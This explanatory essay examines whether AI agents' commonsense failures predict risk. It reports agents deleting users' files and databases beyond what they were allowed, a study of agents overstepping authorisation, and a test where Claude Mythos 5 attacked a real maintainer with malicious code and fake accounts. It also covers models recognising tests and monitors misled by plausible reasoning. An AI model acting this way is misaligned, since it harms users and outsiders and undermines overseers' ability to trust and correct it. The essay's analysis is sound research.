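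TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the developer has since deleted the post. Nobody has verified the story. Several outlets give the same cause, but this adds little evidence if they all relied on that post.

If the story is true, the agent tried to obey the instruction and got a technical detail wrong. Most adults have never heard of a junction, so the mistake doesn't show a commonsense deficit, and a competent programmer in a hurry could write the same script.

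Other deletions look more like typing errors. On Macs and Linux computers, a tilde (~) stands for the user's home folder, which holds nearly all of that person's files. Willison (2025) recorded a case in which Claude Code added a tilde to the end of a command to delete three project folders, which wiped most of the user's Mac. Docker, whose software isolates programs from the rest of a computer, describes a similar case from the previous month. An agent mistakenly created a folder named "~", then tried to delete it and deleted the home folder instead.

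In July 2026, OpenAI looked into a handful of similar reports about its model GPT-5.6. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that the model had usually tried to make the computer's name for the home folder refer to a temporary folder, and had then deleted the real home folder in an "honest mistake" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This mostly happened when users had given the agent full access with no sandbox and no automatic review of its commands. These agents could almost certainly have explained what a tilde does, but they did not apply that knowledge. It is a programmer's knowledge, though, and programmers make such mistakes too.

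The cause is less clear in the case of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. In November 2026, he asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. When he came back from lunch, it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that he recovered them from Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files. The agent blamed its own "carelessness", which doesn't explain why it deleted the files. Cross reports that nobody has disclosed which model it was or how it got access to his files.

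A faulty command could have deleted the folder while the agent was trying to do exactly what Baude wanted, so this may not have been a failure of common sense. The agent may have known, as any human assistant would, that renumbering pages didn't mean throwing away the syllabus.

The same doubt applies to a real case that closely resembles the imagined one about family photographs on a laptop. Shortly after Anthropic launched its Cowork agent in January 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked it to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. It deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, at least 15,000 files, according to Docker. The agent may have misjudged what the family would want to keep, or it may have mistyped a folder name.

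### How often agents overstep

Individual cases can show how accidents happen, but not how often. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often agents go beyond what a user has authorised. The researchers, mostly from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, collected 44 real cases of overstepping from forums, news reports, legal documents and research papers. They rebuilt each case as a task in a simulated environment, then varied the setting, stakes and pressures to get 286 tasks.

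Each task specified the user's instruction, what counted as finishing it, and which actions would exceed it. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent oversteps if it posts there from the user's account. In every task, the agent could finish properly, and nothing technical prevented it from overstepping. It could also contact a simulated user, who answered questions but never volunteered a warning.

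Each task put some pressure on the agent, such as a vague instruction or a forbidden shortcut that took fewer steps than the proper route. In 118 tasks, the pressure came from malicious text that an outsider had supposedly planted.

The study tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and software. Another model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with its judgment on overstepping in 97.

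The one-in-five figure doesn't measure how often agents overstep on ordinary errands, because the study started from situations in which agents had already gone wrong and added pressures that many errands don't have. Overstepping also doesn't always cause an accident. More than a third of the overstepping runs came from tasks in which the forbidden action did no direct harm, such as reacting to one's own work on a coding site. In one respect the figure could be too low, because the study counted only the forbidden actions on its list. In one run, Gemini read a private finance file outside its workspace while looking for a sales target.

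Comparisons within the study are more informative than the overall rate. Zhang's team created 91 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether overstepping would do direct harm. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people would take far more care with a stranger's medical records than with a harmless reaction on a website. The result supports the worry that agents take little extra care over the steps that matter most. Agents also overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%).

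Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. Asking may not have caused the difference, though, because the simulated user was always available and always refused improper requests. Agents also tended to ask too late. In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it first contacted the user after its first forbidden action.

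The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and software. In 24.3% of these sets of three, the agent overstepped at least once. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, the figure would be:

1 − 0.808³ ≈ 47%

An agent that oversteps on a task will often do so again on the next attempt, while one that keeps to its limits will usually keep to them again. This makes it less likely that a second attempt will correct the first.

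The study records what agents did but not why, so it can't separate missing knowledge from unused or disregarded knowledge.

### What incident collections leave out

Public lists of AI incidents can differ on how severe the same accident was, which makes it harder to count and rank accidents from them. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news reports. Its entry on the PocketOS case, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records "significant data loss", though Crane had announced the recovery the day before the entry's date. The AI Incident Database's entry on the same event mentions the recovery.

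A bigger problem is that some accidents are never recorded. Social blunders are much harder to notice than deleted files, a kind of failure that software developers are used to diagnosing and writing about online. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about their own accidents, and firms that sell protection against agents have reasons to publicise other people's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their 44 cases came from public sources in English and may reflect which failures people share.

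The lists also leave out the times when nothing went wrong. A hundred reports of deleted files would be much more alarming if agents had tidied a thousand folders than if they had tidied a billion. So these collections are useful for learning how agents fail and for finding the original statements, but they can't supply the error rate needed for the volume calculation.

### Harm to other people

The PocketOS accident reached beyond one organisation, stranding rental firms and their customers for a weekend. Agents can also trouble outsiders directly by sending messages. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* cites a Bloomberg report of an agent that sent more than 500 unsolicited messages. These accidents annoyed or inconvenienced people but did no lasting, large-scale damage. A model that attacked a real software project during a UK government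 test in July 2026 also affected outsiders, but this wasn't an accident because the attack was a means to the model's goal.

During one week in November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. Attention turned to AI, but the government and the companies said they had no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI hadn't caused its outage, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026).

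According to the same report, organisations are rushing to repair security flaws that AI has found, and hasty repairs can break things. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such repairs. If that is right, the outage was an indirect result of AI's skill at finding flaws and had nothing to do with any lack of common sense in AI.

About 120 children died in Minab, Iran, when a strike hit their school during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces were using Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help select targets. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) draws on press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. By late November, the Pentagon hadn't published its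 findings on the strike.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

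The three suggested causes could all be true, but they have different implications. If the intelligence was out of date, the knowledge was missing, and a person working from the same files might have made the same mistake. If somebody ignored a warning, people or software had the knowledge and didn't act on it. If people relied too much on AI, this was a case of the overtrust that Bundy described.

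Public evidence suggests that people chose the target in Minab and ordered the strike, so it isn't an example of an AI agent causing deaths by accident. But it weakens the assumption that having a human make the final decision is enough protection. Someone who has to approve targets very quickly may not have time to check whether the file's description of a building is still accurate.

### How many accidents common sense would have prevented

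The table gives a rough judgement on each deletion, counting the home-folder cases as one. The last column lists precautions that don't depend on the agent's understanding.

| Accident | Would common sense have prevented it? | What else could have prevented or reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's database | Probably | A key that worked only for web addresses, or a delay before deletion |
| Yue's inbox | Probably | Permission to read emails but not to delete them |
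| Davidov's photos | Possibly | A backup outside the agent's reach |
| Baude's notes | Unknown | Dropbox's earlier versions, which did reverse it |
| The 48,218 files | Probably not | A backup outside the agent's reach |
| The home folders | Probably not | A sandbox |

Common sense would probably have prevented two of the six accidents and might have prevented four. This judgement rests on incomplete accounts, and the cases aren't a fair sample of all accidents. Two of the six probably came from technical errors by agents that understood the request well enough, which suggests that an absurd result doesn't always come from an absurd belief.

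In both of the clearest commonsense failures, the agent was about to do something drastic to another person's property without knowing enough about it, and should have stopped to ask. Neither agent needed an unusual fact about the world, and a habit of checking before an irreversible step would have helped more than general knowledge about disks or email.

A case at the Mythic Society, a learned society in India, suggests that an agent can have enough sense to recognise an accident but still recognise it too late to prevent the damage. The CyberSec Guru, a little-known security site, reports that Claude Code started a deletion script there, realised that files were vanishing and tried to stop it. The script ran for about four minutes because safeguards ended up protecting the runaway command. Recovery software could list the names of the files, but the drive had already erased their contents.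 The story needs better confirmation.

### Rare large accidents

None of these deletions came close to a catastrophe. Selective reporting can't explain this, because nobody could overlook an accident that killed very many people. But agents have been in wide use for only a short time. If they caused a catastrophe once every five years on average, the chance of getting through the first two years without one would be:

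e^(−2/5) ≈ 67%

So we should expect two years without a catastrophe even at a rate that most people would find intolerable. But such a record is fairly good evidence against much higher rates. If agents caused a catastrophe every six months on average, the chance of going two years without one would be only about 2%.

Even this calculation assumes that the danger stays constant. The agents in these cases had access to files, inboxes and a rented disk. The accidents that ended well did so because a copy of the data existed where the agent couldn't reach it. The same kind of unchecked guess that led an agent to delete PocketOS's database could do much more damage in a system that controls physical equipment, where a backup may not help. A record of deleted files offers little evidence about how often that would happen, because it depends on which systems people connect to agents and what other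 safeguards are in place.

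## Whether agents that understand more behave more safely

If capable agents cause accidents because they understand too little, agents that understand more should cause fewer. But if a poor grasp of the world stops agents from carrying out harmful plans, better understanding could make them more dangerous. Researchers have tested parts of this by comparing how stronger and weaker models fail, and by checking whether models act on what they know.

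### Steady and erratic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether AI models tend to go wrong in the same way each time, as if they were pursuing the wrong goal, or in a different way each time. They used a standard piece of statistics that splits error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if every attempt goes wrong in the same way and 1 if the mistakes have no common direction.

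Suppose a café needs ten loaves of bread a day, and three agents keep ordering the wrong number:

| Loaves ordered | Average miss | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | +2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 12 or 8, equally often | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 14 or 10, equally often | +2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

The agent that always orders 12 has the same total error as the one that switches between 12 and 8. The owner can fix the first by subtracting two from every order, but no constant adjustment would fix the second.

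The difference matters more when many firms use the same agent, because steady errors then add up to a shared failure. If 1,000 cafés use the steady agent, together they have 2,000 surplus loaves every day. If they use the erratic one and its mistakes are independent, surpluses in some cafés mostly cancel shortages in others, and the total is usually off by fewer than 130 loaves.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the Chinese model Qwen3. The models answered hard science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about AI safety, and repaired real software (SWE-bench). Each model usually attempted each task at least 30 times.

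For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities a model gave to each option, because a wrong answer isn't wrong by any particular amount. For the software repairs, they recorded which automatic checks each attempt passed. Some of the safety questions were open-ended and had no single right answer, so for those they could measure only how much the answers varied in meaning. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time they asked it about being disconnected.

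The clearest result is that a larger share of models' error was erratic on questions where they wrote out longer reasoning before answering, or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, which might explain the whole pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into two halves by length of reasoning. The half with longer reasoning was noticeably more erratic, although its accuracy was about the same.

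Giving a model more time to think doesn't necessarily make it erratic. When Hägele and colleagues raised the amount of reasoning the models could use, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps a model reasons at unusual length on a particular attempt because it is already confused.

The results for larger models were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on the easiest general knowledge questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to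 move toward it reliably.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. If a model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, its total error is 5 and its error-incoherence is 0.8. Averaging four answers cuts the variance to 1, so the error falls to 2 and the error-incoherence to 0.5.

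An agent usually can't average over repeated attempts at an action because, as Hägele and colleagues point out, it can't reset the world between them. Before deleting a folder, however, it could draft ten plans and check with the user if the plans disagreed about deleting it. That would catch many erratic mistakes, but it would miss a mistake that a gap in common sense caused in all ten plans.

### The forecast of industrial accidents

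Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, there is a stronger case for worrying about accidents than about machines that scheme against us.

The experiments support a weaker claim. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that is erratic error, or variance, so it can rise while erratic error falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a larger one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2. Error-incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.67, even though the larger model makes half as much erratic error.

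All the models also date from 2025, and software repairs that were hard for o3-mini may be easy for its successors. Hägele's results suggest that errors become more consistent once a task is easy. If the same holds for deceiving people or breaking into computers, agents may become more consistent at those too as those tasks get easier for them.

Most of the tasks had a right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training hadn't rewarded anything seriously different from it. They warn that where training does reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve. They therefore think their results make research on badly specified goals more important.

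There is also a difficulty with using the measure to detect a purpose. Suppose an agent running a shop cheats a customer on a fraction *p* of days and behaves perfectly on the rest. If cheating counts as 1 and honesty as 0, the arithmetic is:

error = p, bias² = p², variance = p − p²

error-incoherence = (p − p²) / p = 1 − p

An agent that cheats on one day in 100 therefore scores 0.99, or almost completely erratic, even though each fraud might have involved hours of careful planning toward a single end. The score measures how much the agent's behavior varies between attempts, not how purposeful each attempt is, and a catastrophe might need only one purposeful attempt.

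Erratic errors also aren't the same as a lack of common sense. Most adults couldn't answer GPQA's science questions, and their guesses would be highly erratic even though they have ordinary everyday knowledge. An agent that always mistakes a synchronised folder for a backup does lack common sense, but it makes that error consistently.

Agents doing ordinary work may behave more consistently than the forecast suggests. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, an agent that overstepped on a task often did so again on the next attempt. If the study's overall rate of overstepping also held in the repeated runs, its figures fit a pattern in which agents overstep nearly four times in five on a quarter of the tasks and never on the rest. That pattern would have an error-incoherence of only about 0.2.

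### An attack that continued after the facts changed

A failed safety test gives better evidence about whether agents use what they know. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model's actions affected real people and organisations outside the exercise.

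In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody came to real harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. This might have been an honest mistake, since the network it was supposed to attack really was simulated. If so, telling it that the people were real should have stopped it.

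Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried this in a simulation, using a method close to the rough test for distinguishing missing, unused and disregarded knowledge.

The researchers started from the point just before the model submitted the malicious code. By then, the software had replaced the model's earlier work with a summary, as it did with Yue's emails. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. Then they let the model continue while another program simulated the responses, so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

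After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Giving the model the facts changed what it said about the attack but not what it did, whereas an explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks. So a lack of knowledge can't explain its behavior, at least in the runs with many clarifications. It is harder to tell whether the model failed to consider what it knew or considered it and attacked anyway.

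In their written reasoning, the models in this experiment explicitly considered harm to real people in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In the remaining runs, they appear not to have used their knowledge of that harm, although a model might not write down everything that affects its choice.

When Mythos 5 did consider harm, it often decided that nobody real was involved. In one run, it noted that it was posting in a public place where a real user was active, then called the situation "presumably staged". Mythos 5 seems to have needed a reason to believe that it had no victims, unlike the machines in the older debate, which know what we value but don't care. Häggström's Go player, for example, would admit that its victims were real and carry on.

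The model's reasons were poor. It took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because no responsible exercise would require it to attack a stranger, but this assumes that the exercise required the attack. Sometimes it treated dates in 2026 as evidence that its surroundings were artificial, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

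Ignorance doesn't seem to explain these mistakes, although they look like failures of common sense, since an ordinary adult would ask whether someone who uses AI tools might simply be a person. Ignorance should produce mistakes in both directions, but Järviniemi and colleagues counted 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them.

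Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". In the terms of Hägele's study, the model's mistakes about the maintainer were strongly biased in favour of finishing the task. Järviniemi's team suggests that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them complete their work, true or not. They acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect, because they don't know the details of the training.

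In September, Anthropic published a review of other incidents that supports this account. The review found that Claude models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were sometimes willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Both investigations concern hacking exercises, in which a model is told to attack something and may reasonably expect its surroundings to be artificial. We don't know whether a model would reason the same way about a customer's order or a colleague's email.

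Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between their answers and their actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, never continued the attack. The size of the gap depended on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap, all from Anthropic.

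This is a serious problem for anyone who judges an agent's safety by questioning it. Thorstad was somewhat reassured when a model refused to endorse infecting people with tumours, but most of these models also gave the right answer about harm.

### Whether newer models attack less

Järviniemi's team also ran a larger test to find out how common such attacks are. They created 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target, and counted how often a model instead tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They then looked at why models did not go that far in the other runs.

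| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
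| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a perfect record, but Opus 5.5 mostly decided that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly found that it couldn't carry one out. GPT-5.5 often continued the attack in the replay of the original incident, where Mythos 5 had already done most of the work. The comparison gives some support to the incompetence argument, since a lack of ability did protect outsiders from GPT-5.5, but it also suggests that this protection could easily disappear.

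Attack rates rose with ability from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. The increase in Anthropic's models may be smaller than it looks, because Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often if it had run longer. Anthropic's models newer than Mythos 5 attacked much less. More capable models are therefore not consistently safer or more dangerous.

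The improvement is hard to interpret because the newer models more often recognised what the researchers were testing. Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of runs that researchers might be testing its alignment (whether it would act as people intended). The newer Anthropic models did so much more often. They may have held back because they had better values or because they suspected a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

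A different suspicion, that the responses from its tools were fabricated, may have raised GPT-6 Astra's score. It stated this in 89% of runs, and it was correct. A model that believes nothing is real may attack because it sees no victim, so it might behave better on the real internet. But Astra's attacks were still outside its instructions, and a model can wrongly believe its victims are simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

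### The genie coefficient

Most tests of agents record whether the agent finished a task. In September 2026, Schneier and Raghavan's *AIs as Modern Genies* proposed also measuring how far an agent's actions drift from what the user meant. They call this measure the "genie coefficient", after the genies in stories who grant a wish exactly as worded, even when the person wanted something else.

One of their examples is an agent that got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The user got a place, so a test of completed tasks would count this as a success. They also imagine an insurance agent that clears a backlog of claims by denying them all. Both agents would have low error rates but high genie coefficients.

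The essay describes the coefficient in words, so anyone who wants a number has to decide how to calculate it. A simple version would be the share of finished tasks in which the agent did something that the user would have rejected. Suppose that two agents each attempt 100 tasks:

| Result | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finished acceptably | 30 | 72 |
| Finished in a way the user would reject | 10 | 18 |
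| Not finished | 60 | 10 |

Of the 40 tasks the weaker agent finished, 10 went wrong in this way, a coefficient of 25%. The stronger agent finished 90, of which 18 went wrong, a coefficient of 20%. The stronger agent has the better score, but it produced almost twice as many unwelcome results. People would probably also give it more tasks.

The gym agent shows why this could happen. An agent that couldn't find out how to cancel strangers' bookings would have reported that the class was full. Greater skill gave the agent more ways to reach the goal, including some that the user hadn't thought to rule out. An agent that becomes more skilled also needs more common sense or more restraint to remain as safe as before.

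Nobody can yet say whether genie coefficients fall as models improve, and the related evidence is mixed. Barnett's evidence about GPT-4 is encouraging. However, extra reasoning effort made little difference to overstepping in Zhang's study, and even the best model often missed unstated requirements in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's phone tasks. In AISI's test, which measured something much narrower, the newest OpenAI model did worse than its predecessors, while the newest Anthropic models did better. What developers reward in training may matter as much as the model's capability.

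Schneier and Raghavan think that AI can't yet grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible. But once Mythos 5 had a few facts, it could usually explain that an attack on the maintainer was out of bounds. A high genie coefficient might therefore mean that an agent didn't understand the user, or that it understood and did something else. To tell which, researchers would have to combine the coefficient with the kind of questioning that AISI used.

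A low coefficient wouldn't prove that an agent was safe either, because an agent that did exactly what a thief wanted would have a perfect score. Even a decent user may not care what happens to strangers. If the user who wanted the gym class had been happy to bump another customer, the agent would have stayed close to the user's wishes, and that customer would still have lost the reservation.

### Understanding that helps an agent escape notice

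Recognising a test takes common sense about why people do things, which Petrov used when he doubted the Soviet satellite warning. An agent might similarly notice that nobody would leave a valuable password next to an easy task except to see whether the agent would take it.

An agent that can recognise tests may look safer than it is. Suppose a model attacks outsiders in 20% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never attacks when it does. If it recognises one test in ten, researchers will see attacks in 18% of runs. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises nine tests in ten, they will see attacks in only 2%, even though the two models are equally dangerous when they don't suspect a test.

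Monitoring agents in real use would avoid some of this problem, but the monitors are often AI models that read an agent's actions and reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents because the model's reasoning made its actions sound justified. That model may not have been trying to hide anything, but an agent that understood what its monitor was looking for could produce such reasoning on purpose. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report by AISI researchers published in December, found that many of the properties that let people monitor advanced models are weakening, some faster than expected.

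## What commonsense failures tell a risk forecaster

An agent's decision to order eggs for a café with no stove provides only a little evidence about AI risk. People who read about it may conclude that dangerous AI is decades away, expect a wave of accidents, or stop worrying that machines will ever harm people on purpose. Each of these conclusions needs different evidence.

### How much one mistake can show

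A mistake supports a prediction only if it is more likely when the prediction is true than when it is false. Suppose a forecaster thinks that agents able to cause a catastrophe are equally likely to be two years away or 20 years away. If they are 20 years away, she would expect 95% of agent-run cafés to have something like the egg order. If they are two years away, she would expect 80%. After she hears about one such café, her probability for 20 years should be:

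0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

So the eggs should move the forecaster's estimate from 50% to 54%, and a news story should move it even less. If agents do 10 million tasks a day and botch one in 100, they make 100,000 mistakes a day. If they botch one in 100,000, they still make 100, which is enough for a daily news story. The second set of agents is 1,000 times as reliable, but someone who read only the funniest failure each day could hardly tell the difference. A failure rate on a fixed set of tasks is much more informative.

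To conclude that dangerous ability is *far off*, a forecaster needs to know that the agent lacks a skill a catastrophe would require. Noticing that an official has become suspicious is probably such a skill, while stocking a kitchen probably isn't. The best current model should also still fail when given reminders and second attempts, and successive models should be improving at the skill only slowly.

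That last condition is easy to get wrong. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the longest software tasks that models can finish 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. In April 2026, the figure was one and a half hours, and the median expert on a forecasting panel expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Common sense may improve more slowly than software skills, but a forecaster who relies on an agent's weakness needs measurements of it over time rather than a single embarrassing example.

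Mistakes bear more directly on whether *accidents* are likely now. One deleted database shows that this kind of accident can happen. To estimate how often it will happen, a forecaster needs the number of actions agents take, the share that go wrong, the share of those errors that nobody can reverse, and the record of people doing the same work. Companies that use agents could get many of these figures from their own logs.

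Foolish mistakes are weakest as evidence that *deliberate harm* is unlikely, because they show something about an agent's abilities but almost nothing about what it would do to reach a goal. To learn that, a forecaster would want to watch agents that don't suspect a test in situations where harming somebody would help them finish a task. Poor reasoning can even make deliberate harm more likely. Claude Mythos 5 used very bad arguments to convince itself that its victim was simulated, and then continued the attack.

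The cause of a mistake also affects how long any protection will last. An agent that lacks knowledge may need new training. If it has the knowledge but doesn't use it, a developer might make it more capable in an afternoon by adding a checklist to its software, without training a new model.

### How past predictions have done

In May 2015, Geoff Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, predicted that computers would have common sense within a decade, according to The Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015). He also played down warnings about AI, saying government surveillance scared him more.

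The economist Robin Hanson thought Hinton was badly wrong, and offered to bet the writer Calum Chace $5,000 against $100 that machines would lack common sense on 23 July 2026. Anyone offering those 50-to-1 odds should think the chance of machines having common sense by then is below about 2%. The computer scientist Lemire (2016), in *Common sense in artificial intelligence… by 2026?*, took Chace's side at those odds. Lemire admitted that nobody knew how to solve the problem, but thought the commercial reward was so great that somebody might succeed by trial and error.

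Hanson expected the outcome of his bet with Chace to be clear enough for the two of them to settle on their honour, but neither seems to have announced a result, and who won depends on the wording. Hanson bet against "full human level common sense AI", and he wins on that standard, since even the best agent on ShellBench left more than a third of its everyday chores unfinished. Chace described common sense as a mental model of the world that lets you predict what will happen if somebody does something, such as throwing a chair from a stage into the audience. Chace and Hinton have a good case on that description, because a present-day chatbot can easily explain why people would put up their hands and be upset.

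Lemire had anticipated this difficulty and proposed a test in which a program would have to learn an unfamiliar video game without instructions and play it competently within minutes. He would have accepted a five-year-old's level of play at simple games. A test like this is easier to judge than a bet worded in terms of "common sense".

Bundy was more cautious than Hinton. In his essay worrying about dumb machines, he expected a "zoo" of very different systems, each doing one narrow job. People would coordinate them and step in when a system couldn't handle a task. He was wrong about the zoo, because the same language model can now write code, draft a legal brief and run a shop. But he also predicted that the areas in which AI is foolish would shrink without disappearing, which describes late 2026 very well.

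In July 2021, when language models were still a curiosity to most people, Häggström asked whether making them bigger might be enough to supply the crucial ingredient for AI to surpass people's control over the world. He pointed out that GPT-3 had improved on GPT-2 through size alone, and that nobody knew where such improvements would stop. Language models have since become persuasive writers and capable hackers, so he was right to focus on them. Scale only partly explains their progress, since developers also trained them to reason at length and use tools. No model has taken control of anything on the scale he had in mind.

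Barnett and Besiroglu bet against fast AI progress and lost early. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they disputed a claim that AI might reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years. They listed feats they thought AI wouldn't achieve soon, including winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and having a robot wash dishes and put them away without breaking any. They would lose if more than one happened by the end of 2025, according to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, long before any robot could do the dishes that well.

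Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) list the tests for a bet about human-level AI that Gary Marcus had offered Elon Musk. They also mix written and physical tasks. One test is to turn any mathematical proof written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. This is largely within reach. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI described a new proof of a major conjecture that was in checkable form a day after its models found it. Answering questions about a novel's plot and characters also looks achievable for current models. Writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert user is harder to score, because human programmers seldom manage it either. Working as a competent cook in any kitchen looks the furthest off.

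People who took missing common sense as a sign that broad skill was far away have therefore made poor forecasts. Those who expected the two to arrive together were only partly right, because common sense came much sooner in conversation than in action. A forecaster should predict common sense in conversation separately from common sense in action.

Predictions of accidents are harder to score because many give low probabilities. On the forecasting site Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked about an AI-related infrastructure disaster before 2025. Forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it didn't happen, but somebody who had said 20% would also have expected that outcome.

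### What serious forecasts assume about understanding

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes one kind of understanding an explicit condition of its argument that AI poses an existential risk. The paper considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also have *strategic awareness*, meaning that they plan using models of the world that represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people.

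A strategically aware system, in Carlsmith's sense, could answer certain questions about as well as a person can, such as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It would also use that knowledge to make its plans. An agent that could explain how people react to threats but didn't use that knowledge when planning wouldn't qualify.

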